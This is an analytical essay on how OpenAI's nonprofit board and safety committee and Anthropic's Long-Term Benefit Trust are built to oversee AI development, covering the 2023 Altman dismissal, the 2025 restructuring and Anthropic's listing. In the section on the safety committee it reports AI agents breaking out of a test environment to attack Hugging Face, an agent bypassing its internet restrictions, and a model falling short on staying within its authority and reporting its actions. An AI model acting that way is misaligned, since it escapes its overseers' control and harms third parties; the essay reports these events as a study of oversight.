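The company was "capped-profit", meaning that its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The investment terms stated that the mission came before profit and advised investors to think of their money as a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board and no vote in choosing its members.

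The board was self-perpetuating. A majority of the directors elected new members and could also remove a colleague without cause. The directors were therefore protected from investors but not from each other, much like the directors of Novo Nordisk's foundation.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and the others could not agree on replacements. That left Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Four votes were a majority on a board of six but would have been one short on a board of nine, so the vacancies made it possible to dismiss the chief executive. At Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, the independent directors lost their majority because of vacancies.

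### The dismissal

On Friday 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples in public. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

Some of the directors' reasons for removing Altman became public later. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever gave his account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence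 came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. It concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. These findings can be reconciled with Toner's account, because a board cannot oversee a company through its chief executive if it doesn't believe him, whatever the subject. But few of the staff had seen the evidence, and the directors were asking them to accept the loss of a popular leader with one sentence of explanation.

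### Five days

Microsoft learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became their second interim chief executive in three days. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

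On Monday 20 November employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. About 500 people signed at first, and the number grew to at least 738 of roughly 770 employees. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

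Late on 21 November the two sides reached an agreement in principle. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined him. Taylor became chair and still held the post when Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) described the nonprofit's spending plans. Altman returned to the board in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review.

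### Why protected directors gave way

Nobody broke the rules that protected the directors. Microsoft could not outvote them, no court ordered them out, and they could legally have stayed. But if 738 employees had left, the directors would have controlled a company of about 30 people, and Microsoft, its largest investor, would have employed the rest. Microsoft also supplied the company's computing power and held a licence to much of its technology, so the researchers could probably have resumed their work there fairly quickly.

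That gave even a director who cared only about the mission a reason to settle, because the same people would have built the same systems inside an ordinary corporation, with no nonprofit above them. The counterargument was that a move would at least have slowed them down. Toner told executives during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of a charity's duties but a very poor way to win over its staff. Sutskever testified that the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but that the idea ran into practical obstacles.

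It is hard to say how much the staff's threat to resign came from loyalty, anger at the lack of an explanation, or money. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and a collapse would have made their stakes worth far less. Each of these motives would have put the same pressure on the directors.

Staggered terms, removal only for cause and an outside nominator would not have relieved the pressure on OpenAI's directors. These protections restrict people who want to replace a director, and here the directors resigned. OpenAI's staff and investors pressed the protected outsiders themselves to leave, whereas at The Times the pressure had fallen on the editor.

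A successor whom the staff trusted and evidence the directors could publish might also have helped. A contract term barring Microsoft from hiring the staff in bulk might have helped too, although other employers would still have recruited them.

Because only the directors had the legal power to fill board seats, Altman's supporters had to negotiate with them over the new board. The directors kept one of their own on it, kept Altman off it for nearly four months and obtained an investigation. Ben & Jerry's former directors, by contrast, got no say over their successors.

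Investors later put pressure on the board by attaching conditions to their funding. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. A $40 billion round led by the Japanese group SoftBank could reportedly shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. The board could still refuse to restructure, but OpenAI would then risk losing funding.

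### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, objected, using the same authority over charities that Pennsylvania's attorney general had used at Hershey. OpenAI revised the plan in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October of that year.

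The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance profit, a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Profits are no longer capped. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

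The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that OpenAI signed, gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The word "sole" applies only to appointments, so the memorandum does not rule out other shareholders also having a right to remove directors. If they did, only the Foundation could fill the vacancies.

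The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the business, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. These powers resemble those of the founders share at Reuters, except that Class N shares give control at all times. But the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. It would presumably have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice, since the memorandum requires this before the Foundation consents to a change of control.

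The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main safety conditions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require changes, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

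Under that last clause, the committee could still stop a model if OpenAI's management weakened its safety thresholds, a protection that Meta's Oversight Board lacks. California's memorandum reinforces this power by requiring a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions.

The memorandum protects the committee's powers much more than its members. It names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair, and it bars the chair from sitting on the company's board but lets him observe its meetings. It sets no terms for members and no grounds for removing them, and no outsider nominates them. The Foundation must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum requires no such notice for replacing members.

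Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University raised another objection (Fortune, 2026). Neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, so he expects that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. A director told to consider only that mission could argue in good faith for releasing a useful model quickly, because it would help people sooner. The company must also follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that does discuss safety, which weakens the objection a little.

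### Nine directors on both boards

After the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance". Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year, by 28 October 2026.

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY to both its own board and the company's. On 9 September it announced that Paul Christiano would join the Foundation's board and the safety committee, but would only be an observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a nonprofit research group and worked on testing AI models for the US government.

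Christiano's appointment met Delaware's condition about seven weeks early. California's wording was slightly different, requiring "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant a director in office when OpenAI signed in October 2025, somebody would have had to leave the company's board, and nobody is known to have done so. OpenAI's website had described the requirement that way, saying that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Critics have not pressed the point. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published around the anniversary, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though barely.

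The memorandum also requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first report was due at about the same time as the second director. It had not appeared by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that campaigned against the restructuring.

The Foundation's board now has eleven members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. To dismiss a company director, the other two would need the votes of four of those nine, who might be voting to remove a colleague or themselves. Christiano's arrival did add expertise and a sceptic. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make that risk acceptable.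 He also asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they can verify and not to treat his joining as an endorsement.

Critics argue that nine people cannot reliably put the mission first in one meeting and the company's investors first in the next. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did impose its judgement in November 2023, which counts against his claim, but the result also weakens the case for nonprofit control because it gave the board's successors a strong reason not to try again.

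Money adds to the problem. According to *Not For Private Gain*, Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to appear on its website. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which it says Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. The Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI Group, so it would lose about $26 billion on paper if halting a release cut the company's value by $100 billion. The California memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but that board decides who counts as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each, and the company's compliance chief helps provide it.

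Overlap has a practical advantage because directors who attend the company's board meetings hear about problems early. Kolter gets much the same benefit as an observer, since he receives everything the company's board receives. But if management does not tell that board about an incident, he won't hear of it that way either.

### What the committee is known to have done

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no pushback. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. He did not make clear which models were involved or whether the delays lasted days or months.

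Two months later about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required", and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

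The attack happened during a test, before any release. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so on paper it could have intervened. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. A veto over releases alone would do little to prevent harm that a model causes before anyone proposes releasing it.

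After an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and their use with outside tools. It then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems and a member of its management, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In November, OpenAI cited the September pause as an example of its own safety decisions and said it had hurt the company competitively, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

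| Decision or event | Who gave the public account | Committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Two delayed releases, dates not public | Kolter, in court | Formally requested both delays |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, from July 2026 | OpenAI | Oversees it, according to OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Had the power to stop it and did not |
| Pause in training and testing, September 2026 | OpenAI | None known |
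| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Head of safety systems | None known |

The committee may have done more than this. Management might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it expected the committee to refuse, in which case the veto worked without being used. It might also have acted for its own reasons, since it was facing government inquiries and bad publicity. Outsiders could not tell these explanations apart, but the difference matters for whether management would hold back again once the publicity fades. The test of the committee would be a release that management badly wants and the committee opposes, and the public record does not clearly contain one.

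A refusal to release a model would probably be easier to sustain than the dismissal of 2023. Employees are less likely to resign over a three-month delay than over losing their chief executive, and the committee can explain a delay with test results. But a long halt that threatened the company's funding or the value of employees' shares could create the same pressure again.

The committee's members are part-time directors, so they also need staff to read those test results. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has any staff for overseeing the company, though it has hired several people to give away money. Taylor testified in the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation could change this, because the company must supply the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge.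 If the two disagree about what that means, the Foundation's board decides.

### Whether the attorneys general can make the terms hold

The usual reply to criticism of the overlapping boards is that the promises no longer depend only on the directors. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. The attorney general's office meets members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, and it can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission, described it as a substantial improvement on the original plan.

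This is an advantage over Ben & Jerry's, where a judge found that the independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf. OpenAI's committee does not need to be able to sue if an attorney general is willing to. California has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so its interest has continued since the signing.

The attorneys general can enforce some terms more easily than others. They can easily check whether two directors stay off the company's board. It is much harder to prove that a director deciding on a release considered shareholders' interests when he should have considered only humanity's. The memorandum guarantees the committee the right to object, but a court cannot make the committee willing to use it, and a committee that approves everything breaks no rule.

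OpenAI and the attorney general can also end the memorandum by written agreement. A future attorney general could therefore release OpenAI from it, as a British minister did for the owner of The Times. California elects its attorney general, and OpenAI has its headquarters, employs people and pays taxes in the state. The memorandum begins by listing those benefits, and its first term is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California.

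OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which would be an early test of these arrangements. The Foundation would have to approve any new voting shares or changes to the rights attached to Class N, and nine of the eleven people deciding would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

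## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a protected council called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust chooses its own members and elects company directors, but has no direct power over any product. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can stop a release, but its members have little protection from removal.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and investors valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic kept the trust but, before the listing, created a founders share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The trust now formally elects most of the board, but it can fill only three of the seven seats without the founders' cooperation.

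### The design of 2023

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to look for legal weaknesses and suitable members. Anthropic then announced a trust with five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in the company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Its purpose matches the one in Anthropic's charter, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries such as the founder's children can sue trustees for mismanaging it. A purpose trust also needs someone who can sue trustees if they ignore its purpose. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers on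 the design, the company can do so, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of Anthropic's shares for long enough.

The company and its investors have good reasons to sue trustees who interfere too much, but fewer reasons to sue trustees who do nothing. An investor who cared about safety could sue inactive trustees only with a large enough holding, and a member of the public could not sue them.

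Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair;
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action;
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation;
- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026;
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

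Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, with no outside nominator. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, but the trustees make the decision.

The trust's main power came from a new class of shares, Class T, which had very little economic value. These shares let the trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust was to elect a majority within four years. Investors received their own board seat when the shares were created.

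Class T stock also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. This right is much weaker than those attached to the founders share at Reuters or the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares, whose holders can block some changes. To stop an action, a trust that only receives notice has to persuade the directors or replace them.

The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

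### One-year terms

Trustees serve one-year terms that are not staggered, so a hostile party that filled every vacancy would have a majority within a year.

Trustees can be re-elected, but that possibility alone does not give them much protection. Shah's colleagues have presumably re-elected him several times, since he was still chair in October 2026, three years after his appointment. Borbély and Eckert were also eligible for re-election at FIFA, but they were not re-elected.

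The better reply is that the trustees decide who is re-elected, so short terms give Anthropic no more chance to interfere than they gave Unilever at Ben & Jerry's.

The danger to a trustee's seat comes from the other trustees. If a simple majority decides, three trustees can drop the other two within a year without giving a reason. A trustee who wants to confront the company therefore needs two allies both to act and to keep the seat. Morley and colleagues defend the short terms as a way to make trustees accountable to their peers. That is reasonable for a body with no outside supervisor, but peers can also punish a trustee for raising a valid concern before they recognize it themselves.

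Staggered three-year terms would have kept some of this accountability and given a lone dissenter more time. Non-renewable terms, Maduro's remedy at FIFA, would protect dissenters better, but the trust, which has been slow to recruit, would have to do so more often.

### Trustees and directors since 2023

Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust was slow to replace them. By October 2025 Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, had taken one of the empty seats. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that the trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, to the other, which had been empty for about 21 months. For part of that time only three trustees were serving, so two people may have been enough for a majority.

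By September 2026 Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had also joined. Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke hold four of the five seats, so at most one original member besides Shah can remain, and at least three of the first five left within about three years. There is no public evidence that Anthropic pushed anyone out. The long vacancies are more worrying than the departures because they happened while the trust was due to gain influence over the board.

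The membership has also moved away from AI research. Christiano was the only one of the first five trustees with a career in alignment, and the four known to be serving in late 2026 come from global health, security policy, law and economics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with those backgrounds may be better at choosing directors, which is most of the job. They are less likely to notice a badly designed safety test and would need outside experts to point it out.

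The trust's share of the board grew roughly as planned. In late 2023 it elected one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, the trust had the right to elect a majority, about a year before the deadline.

### Five classes of shares

In October, Anthropic made public its prospectus, the document a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public in the United States. It filed an amended version on 2 November. Anthropic's structure has five classes of stock, and the company acknowledged that no public company has had one quite like it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

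| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds one share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and a public benefit fund | None on general matters | Yes |
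| T | The trust, which holds one share | Elects Class T directors | No |

The members of Founder LLC are Anthropic's seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four founders can decide. The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, but four of them, with roughly 6% between them, can direct more votes than all the other shareholders combined. Selling new shares does not dilute the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote.

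The trust's Class T share has no effect on ordinary shareholder votes. It carries no right to profits, and the trust cannot sell it.

### Who fills the seven seats

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, which is accurate but incomplete. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* divides the board into three groups:

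- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Class A and Class F shareholders elect three, and the founders have a majority of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would eventually have been able to elect and remove three of five directors on its own. It can still elect three on its own, but now out of seven, which is 43% of the board instead of 60%.

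A Nasdaq rule also gives the founders influence over the seventh seat. Listed companies normally need independent directors to oversee nominations, but a "controlled company" is exempt. Anthropic counts as controlled because the trust can elect a majority of the board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's formal majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can withhold the fourth seat from the trust.

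The consent rule makes the seventh director unusually secure. The trust cannot act alone to remove a seventh director who sides with management, and the founders cannot start the removal of one who sides with the trust. The original choice therefore matters a great deal. If the trust and the committee cannot agree on a candidate, the seat may stay empty, or a sitting director may stay on, since Delaware directors normally serve until somebody replaces them.

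An empty seat would leave three directors on each side. A proposal to dismiss the chief executive would then fail on a tie, so the founders could protect him by refusing consent. But the board also has to approve share issues and large acquisitions, and the three directors chosen by the trust could block those. The tie would hurt the founders more if they needed board approval, and the trust more if it wanted the board to restrain them.

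The consent rule requires both sides to find a director they can accept. Without it, five trustees with one-year terms could install a majority that had never met the management, and Anthropic will spend enormous sums and needs a board that works. But a council meant to overrule the founders is weaker if they have to approve the director who would cast the deciding vote.

Under the 2023 rules, a change that materially reduced the trust's rights needed either the trustees' agreement or approval from a supermajority of stockholders. If the consent rule reduced those rights, the trustees presumably accepted it, which would be the most important decision they are known to have taken part in. They may have received something in return, or judged that the founders were more likely than public investors to protect the mission.

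### Who can remove whom

| Position | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | The other trustees, after consulting the company | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term |
| Three directors | The trust | The trust |
| Seventh director | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The trust, with the same consent |
| Three directors | Class A and Class F shareholders | The same shareholders, with the founders in the majority |
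| Chief executive | The board | A majority of the board |

The trust's position is firmest on the three directors it elects alone. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove these directors without cause, because only the holders of a class of stock can remove that class's directors without cause.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that this would remain true even after the trust elected a majority of the board, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either. To remove him, the trust would have to elect directors willing to vote for his removal and win the support of the seventh director. Those directors might side with management instead, as Air Products' nominees did at Airgas.

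Anthropic's lawyers presented this distance as an advantage after OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat.

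Israel was probably right that five trustees cannot dismiss a chief executive over a weekend. But Anthropic's share classes would not stop its staff from threatening to leave for a large investor, as OpenAI's staff did. Amazon and Google have no general vote through their Class N shares, but they supply much of the company's computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business and $111 billion with Google's.

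### When the founders leave

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". When two or fewer founders or their successors remain, a transition period begins and the Class F share starts to expire, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The employees' Class E shares end with the Class F share.

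Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. This adds little protection against a takeover while the Class T share exists, because a buyer of every Class A share could elect only the shareholders' directors, who would be a minority of the board whatever the timing of elections. Staggering would matter if the trust had lost its share. If seven seats were split into groups of three, two and two, a new owner would need to win two groups to get four directors, which would take between one and two years.

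Staggered terms could also make it harder for the trust to replace a poorly chosen director. Under the Delaware default, the trust could not dismiss the director at will and might have to wait up to three years for the term to end. Anthropic's charter could easily depart from that default, and may already do so.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This is plausible, because no other holder would have 50.1% of the votes and the founders would no longer control the nominating committee. But the seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and they believe AI may become immensely powerful soon, so the trust may gain real authority long after the decisions it was set up to influence.

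### The kill switch

The trust agreement and the company's charter set out three ways to change the trust or its powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree. This was possible only until the trust could elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders agrees, without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic calls the supermajority route a "failsafe", and its lawyers describe it as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. The company reasoned in 2023 that the trust was an experiment, so somebody had to be able to correct it if it went wrong. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it learned more and expected the stakes to be higher.

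The reported threshold is 85% of the votes, but this is unconfirmed because neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account gives the number. Neither source specifies whether the founders' votes count, which makes a large difference.

At 85%, removal fails if holders of more than 15% oppose it, but exactly 15% is not enough to block it. The table applies this threshold to three ways of counting. The top row treats the Class F share as 50.1% of the total, as it is on general matters.

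| Votes that count | What abolishing the trust needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class F | The founders' share and about 70% of Class A | The founders alone, or holders of just over 30% of Class A |
| Class A only, including the founders' own shares | 85% of Class A | Holders of more than 15% of Class A |
| Class A only, excluding the founders' own shares | 85% of the other Class A shares | Outside holders of more than 15% of those shares |

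If the Class F share counts, nobody can abolish the trust against the founders' wishes, because everyone else has only 49.9% of the vote. If the founders favour abolition, they need another 34.9 of Class A's 49.9 percentage points, or about 70% of Class A, and their own Class A shares would supply part of that. The trust would therefore be in much more danger in a dispute with the founders than in one with investors alone.

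If only Class A counts, the founders are close to being able to block abolition alone. They hold about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, the company is worth about $1.1 trillion, which implies roughly 13 billion shares, so the founders hold about 13%. But some of the 13 billion shares have no general vote. Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion, or over 1.2 billion shares. If all of these are in Class N, the founders hold about 16% of the voting shares, just over the threshold for blocking abolition.

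The founders' share of the vote may fall, because they have promised to give 80% of their Anthropic wealth to charity. If they gave away that proportion of their shares, they would keep about 340 million, around 3% of the voting stock. The recipients could vote any Class A shares they received as they chose, and Class N shares would not count in the vote.

The difficulty of reaching the threshold also depends on whether it applies to all votes in existence or only to those cast. If it applies to all votes, not voting has the same effect as voting against abolition. The trust would then survive if holders of more than 15% of the votes did not take part, even if everyone who voted wanted to end it. Small investors often do not vote, so the listing may have made the trust harder to abolish. About 980 million shares, roughly 7% of the total, went to new public investors, which is nearly half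 of the 15% needed to block abolition.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus differently, writing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. With the Class F share at 50.1% and a threshold of 85%, they could do so only if the employees' Class E votes supplied most of the missing 34.9 points, or if Anthropic has changed the rule. Class E exists for votes on special matters, and employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

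If he is right, outside investors matter less than the 2023 design suggests, and the power to end the trust lies with the people who run the company and work there. Employees who have pledged their shares to charity may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, but they also depend on the founders for their jobs.

The trustees could also give up powers voluntarily, with the stockholders' agreement. If the stockholders' approval takes only an ordinary majority and the Class F share counts toward it, the founders could provide that majority alone. Three trustees and four founders might then be able to rewrite the trust together.

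Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust loses its share. Even if someone not committed to the mission acquires the share, the directors must still follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, according to The Standard. Those provisions would then be harder to enforce. As Anthropic pointed out in 2023, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and a public benefit corporation does not make its directors answerable to the wider public. The trust was meant to make up for that lack of accountability.

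### What the trust has done so far

The trust exercises its power most clearly when it chooses directors. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. In late September the shareholders' three seats were going to the two Amodeis and a person Anthropic had not yet named, so Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell probably hold seats that the trust fills.

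These directors have run or overseen large organisations, but none is known for work on AI safety. Perhaps the trustees wanted people whom a chief executive would find hard to ignore, which is a sensible aim if the trust has to work through persuasion. Their appointment also means that two people from outside AI research sit on the committee that looks at risks from AI.

Anthropic has made decisions that cost it money. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. The prospectus describes these as the company's own choices. The trustees may have encouraged them, but no public evidence shows this, and the founders have argued for this kind of restraint since before the trust existed.

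There is also no public record of open conflict between the trust and the company. The trust is not known to have removed a director, refused to re-elect one over a policy disagreement or publicly objected to a release. No one has tried to use the kill switch. The trustees may simply agree with the founders most of the time.

A disagreement is easy to imagine, however. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. Suppose the trustees concluded that this was too dangerous and that the company should slow down alone. They could ask for information and argue with the directors. If that failed, they could replace three directors, who would then have to win over the seventh. Those four could order a pause and replace the chief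 executive if he refused.

Anthropic could afford a fairly long pause in releasing new models. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and $69.8 billion of its spending commitments fall due within 12 months. But those commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and Anthropic would struggle to pay for the later years if it stopped releasing new models. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

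## Do protected guardians do too little or too much?

Anthropic's trustees are not known to have opposed the company openly, and three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman left the board within days. Legal scholars draw opposite lessons from such records. Some expect guardians to give way whenever the mission becomes expensive, while Fried and Reiter of Harvard worry more that guardians who answer to nobody will start fights that hurt both the investors and the mission.

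### Why guardians might give way

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift" in companies with many small shareholders. A bidder might offer a good price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, because her few shares will not decide the outcome and she doesn't feel responsible for it. The company's directors, who want to keep control, may then start polluting themselves so that a bidder has nothing extra to offer. Hart and Zingales suggested taking power away from shareholders, for example through charter clauses or a board like a charitable foundation's.

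OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. The argument has four steps:

1. A young AI company needs scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power. It cannot pay for them entirely in cash, and banks rarely lend to start-ups, so it pays partly in shares.
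2. Shares change what staff and suppliers want. Someone on a fixed salary usually prefers a stable employer, because a collapse would cost her the job and a triumph would bring her little extra. Once she owns shares, she gains from the triumph too and has more reason to accept risk.
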